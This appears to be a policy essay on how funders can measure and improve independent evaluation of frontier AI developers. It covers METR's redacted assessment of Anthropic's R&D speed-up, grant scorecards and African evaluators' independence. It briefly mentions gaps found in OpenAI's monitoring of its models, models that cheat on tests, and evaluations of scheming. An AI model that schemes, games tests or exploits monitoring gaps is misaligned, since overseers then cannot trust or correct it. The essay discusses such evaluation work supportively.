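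Counting developers has a different problem, because it treats ten days of sending prompts to a model the same as eleven weeks inside the company. A stricter rule would count a developer only if outsiders had examined its most capable internal model in the past six months. Under that rule, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* would have counted for four developers in March 2026.

Developers ran 68% of the evaluations in the system cards studied earlier, so the baseline for outside evaluators is 32%. A developer could raise the outside share by citing several quick outside tests or by cutting its own testing. The share can also fall while outsiders do more, if developers' own testing grows faster. Some of the most important outside work may never be included in the share because it isn't tied to the release of a particular model.

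A funder should record separately which models, documents and staff an evaluator could reach, and what it could publish, because depth of access is hard to put on one scale. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could use the companies' internal models and read their raw chains of thought. At Anthropic in the autumn, it had internal records and interviews but did not try the unreleased models. Access also isn't enough on its own, and EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

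The time to publication depends on the starting date used. METR published its November assessment a week after finishing work at Anthropic, but 12 weeks after starting. Its companion review, released the same day, assessed the risks from models that Anthropic had on 15 July, just over 16 weeks earlier. The best starting date is the day most of a developer's staff can first use a model, since the risks inside the company begin around then. A delay can be justified, for example while a company repairs a weakness that attackers could exploit.

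Changes to decisions matter most and are the hardest to verify. In its November progress report, METR (2025) told supporters that each of its main lines of work would feed into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk, and a funder can ask for examples. After METR and Redwood Research found holes in OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. A funder should count this as a reported change until someone checks it. A developer may also take credit for a change it had already planned, and a good evaluation that confirms a sensible decision will not change it.

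### A scorecard for a grant that doubles staff

Suppose an organisation has 12 evaluators, and three developers each give them ten days to send prompts to every new model. A grant pays for 12 more evaluators at $470,000 a year each, including benefits, or about $5.6 million a year in total. The developers do not change their terms. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Year before the grant | Second year of the grant | How to read it |
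|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 3 | 3 | No change |
| Assessments published | 6 | 12 | Doubled |
| Outside evaluations in the three developers' system cards | 30 of 100 | 36 of 150 | Six more, but the share fell from 30% to 24% |
| Access | Ten days of prompts | Ten days of prompts | No change |
| Typical time from end of testing to publication | 60 days | 30 days | Faster, because more people can write up results |
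| Confirmed decisions changed | 1 | 1 | No change |

An annual report could truthfully state that the grant had doubled output and halved delays even if outsiders still knew nothing about what happens inside the three companies before a model is nearly finished.

The six extra assessments cost about $940,000 each, but some might have happened without the grant. If a similar organisation without a grant went from six assessments to nine over the same period, the grant probably added only three, at about $1.9 million each.

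This grant still did some good, because more evaluators can run more tasks in ten days and check one another's work. But doubling the staff again would be a poor use of money. The funder should make its next payment depend on a better access agreement, or pay for work that doesn't need a developer's permission, such as building harder tasks and reviewing the risk reports that developers publish.

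### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had much better access for its November assessment than the organisation in the scorecard had, but the public could see little of the evidence. METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It got better access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

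The report is about 100 pages long. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

Readers can examine the part of the case based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists these limits and still considers the central finding significant.

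But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

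Anthropic had said in October that it treats information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. It told METR that the redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Anthropic's reason is good for some of this material, because knowing which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome could save a rival months of work, and a faster race would probably be more dangerous. But the same reason could apply to almost any detailed evidence about research speed, and METR recorded the reason without endorsing it.

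Redactions were much lighter in METR's other work this year. For a review in March, METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's sabotage report that included five passages missing from the public version. METR wrote in the *Frontier Risk Report* that, apart from exceptions it noted, no company had removed information important to the report's conclusions. METR therefore had better access in the autumn, but less of the evidence was public.

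Even so, the public learned something through METR's access that it would not otherwise have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

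### What more money could have changed

Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is a little over half a person-year, which costs about $250,000 at $470,000 per person-year. A donor could have doubled the team for another $250,000, less than half a percent of METR's recent commitments.

A bigger team could have interviewed more people and tested more ways of analysing the benchmarks. It could also have replaced the member who was discussing a job with Anthropic, instead of having a colleague without the conflict review the work, as METR did. That member eventually declined an offer. With several additional experienced people, METR could have done the same assessment at another developer, if one had agreed.

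More funding might have improved access slightly. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and a larger team might have had time to use them.

Grants could not have removed the redactions or stopped Anthropic from dropping, halfway through, a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that more funding doesn't remove.

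Changing this requires better terms or legal power. Anthropic could agree to publish the redacted evidence after a year, when it would be less useful to rivals. It could also let a second evaluator see the same material and say whether it agrees. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) Lawmakers could then read the full report without Anthropic's rivals seeing it, though lawmakers would need experts to interpret it.

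It is too early to say whether the assessment changed any decisions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes further than METR's finding about the early warning threshold and thinks Anthropic has already reached the "dramatic acceleration" described in its safety policy. A funder can look up what that policy requires next and check in six months whether Anthropic did it.

### Countries and groups without access

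A count of participants can hide who controls an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, proposes examining four things: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power includes design authority, which is control over what an evaluation tests and how it scores the results, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and models it needs. Access covers the terms on which others provide those resources. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the setting where people will use the AI. Independence is whether evaluators can choose their subject, run tests, publish results and continue without anyone else's approval.

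The two parts of power give four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a study run from Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or the work uses none | The African research community Masakhane tested models using free credits from OpenAI |
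| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition on computing paid for by a grant |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed |

The study classified four of 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 as extractive, five as dependent and three as having constrained independence. No team that controlled only the design had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the study counts being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence, but it is still a useful warning to funders who pay only for ideas.

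Kenya's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case. In one international exercise, it labelled and analysed models' answers in Kiswahili, and in the next it designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But no public document shows Kenya running a model in either exercise, and the institutes leading the work supplied the scoring tools. Those tools were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice scoring mistakes had little control over the tools.

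National income doesn't fully explain this, since there is no record of Canada running the models either. Both countries may have chosen their roles, and public reports may leave out some of what they did.

Large computing grants wouldn't necessarily help. The Barcelona study needed only one consumer graphics card, and Sunbird used about 20 hours on advanced chips for one study, worth perhaps $60 at $3 an hour. The African hospitals lacked the expertise and authority to run the evaluation themselves. The study also treats grants as giving evaluators more control than free credits, because a provider can withdraw its credits. A small cash grant can therefore do more for a team's independence than a much larger gift of computing from a developer.

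All 12 projects depended on resources that would run out. A funder who wants lasting evaluators in poorer countries should pay for permanent staff and several years of computing, and insist that partners let the evaluators run models themselves and publish separately. Its scorecard should also include whether the team could repeat the test next year without asking anyone.

METR's work at Anthropic would not pass that test. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the data and could end METR's access. That arrangement is close to dependent innovation in the study's terms, even though METR has far more money than Masakhane.

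### Does evaluation put the burden of proof on the wrong side?

Some people who want to stop the development of superintelligent AI oppose expanding evaluation. They argue that a company building something that might kill everyone should have to prove it is safe. They object that evaluation lets the company continue until an outsider proves that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluation may also take money and attention that could have gone to campaigning for a law.

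METR could not find an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities, which shows why this objection is serious. If only proof of danger can stop a release, such uncertainty favours the developer.

But even if a law put the burden of proof on developers, competent people would still have to judge the evidence. American drug companies have had to show since 1938 that new medicines are safe and since 1962 that they work, and government scientists assess the evidence. METR already does similar work, and in May it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion of a risk report. Without a strict law, Anthropic could carry on, but with one it might have had to stop until it produced a better argument.

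The critics are therefore right that voluntary evaluation leaves the burden on the wrong party, but abolishing the evaluators would not shift it. A donor who accepts their argument should fund more reviews of developers' safety cases and campaigns for failed reviews to have consequences.

### Can alarming results help developers?

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, the policy writer Anton Leicht objects that an evaluation that finds a model capable of scheming or hacking also advertises how capable the model is. He argues that developers can encourage such results through the access they give evaluators and the findings they include in their system cards. In his view, evaluators also have a reason to produce them, because journalists will write almost the same headline whether a model misbehaves in 1% of tests or 50%.

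METR's November finding has this problem. According to AP's summary (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would frighten some readers and impress some investors.

Leicht worries more that people will get used to ignoring evaluation results. If developers keep releasing models after alarming evaluations and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators were wrong before. When he wrote, around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, no country required models to pass particular evaluations before release.

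Many outside findings make poor advertisements. No developer gains customers from a report that its model cheats on tests or that its monitoring has gaps. If independent evaluators disappeared, developers could still advertise alarming results from their own tests, and readers would have nobody else to ask.

Leicht would also keep evaluations, but he would put more effort into measuring how often models misbehave under ordinary conditions and would separate evaluators from the groups that campaign for mandatory testing. He wants each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and to specify whether the concern is the current model or a later one. METR's November review partly did this by judging the current risk low while warning about the threshold.

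Making release recommendations would put an evaluator under more pressure, because the developer controls the evaluator's access to the model. Leicht suggests that a neutral body could combine several evaluators' results and make the recommendation instead. Until such a body exists, a funder could ask its grantees to publish, before each test, what result would lead them to advise a delay. The developer could still ignore the advice, but the funder could count how often that happened.
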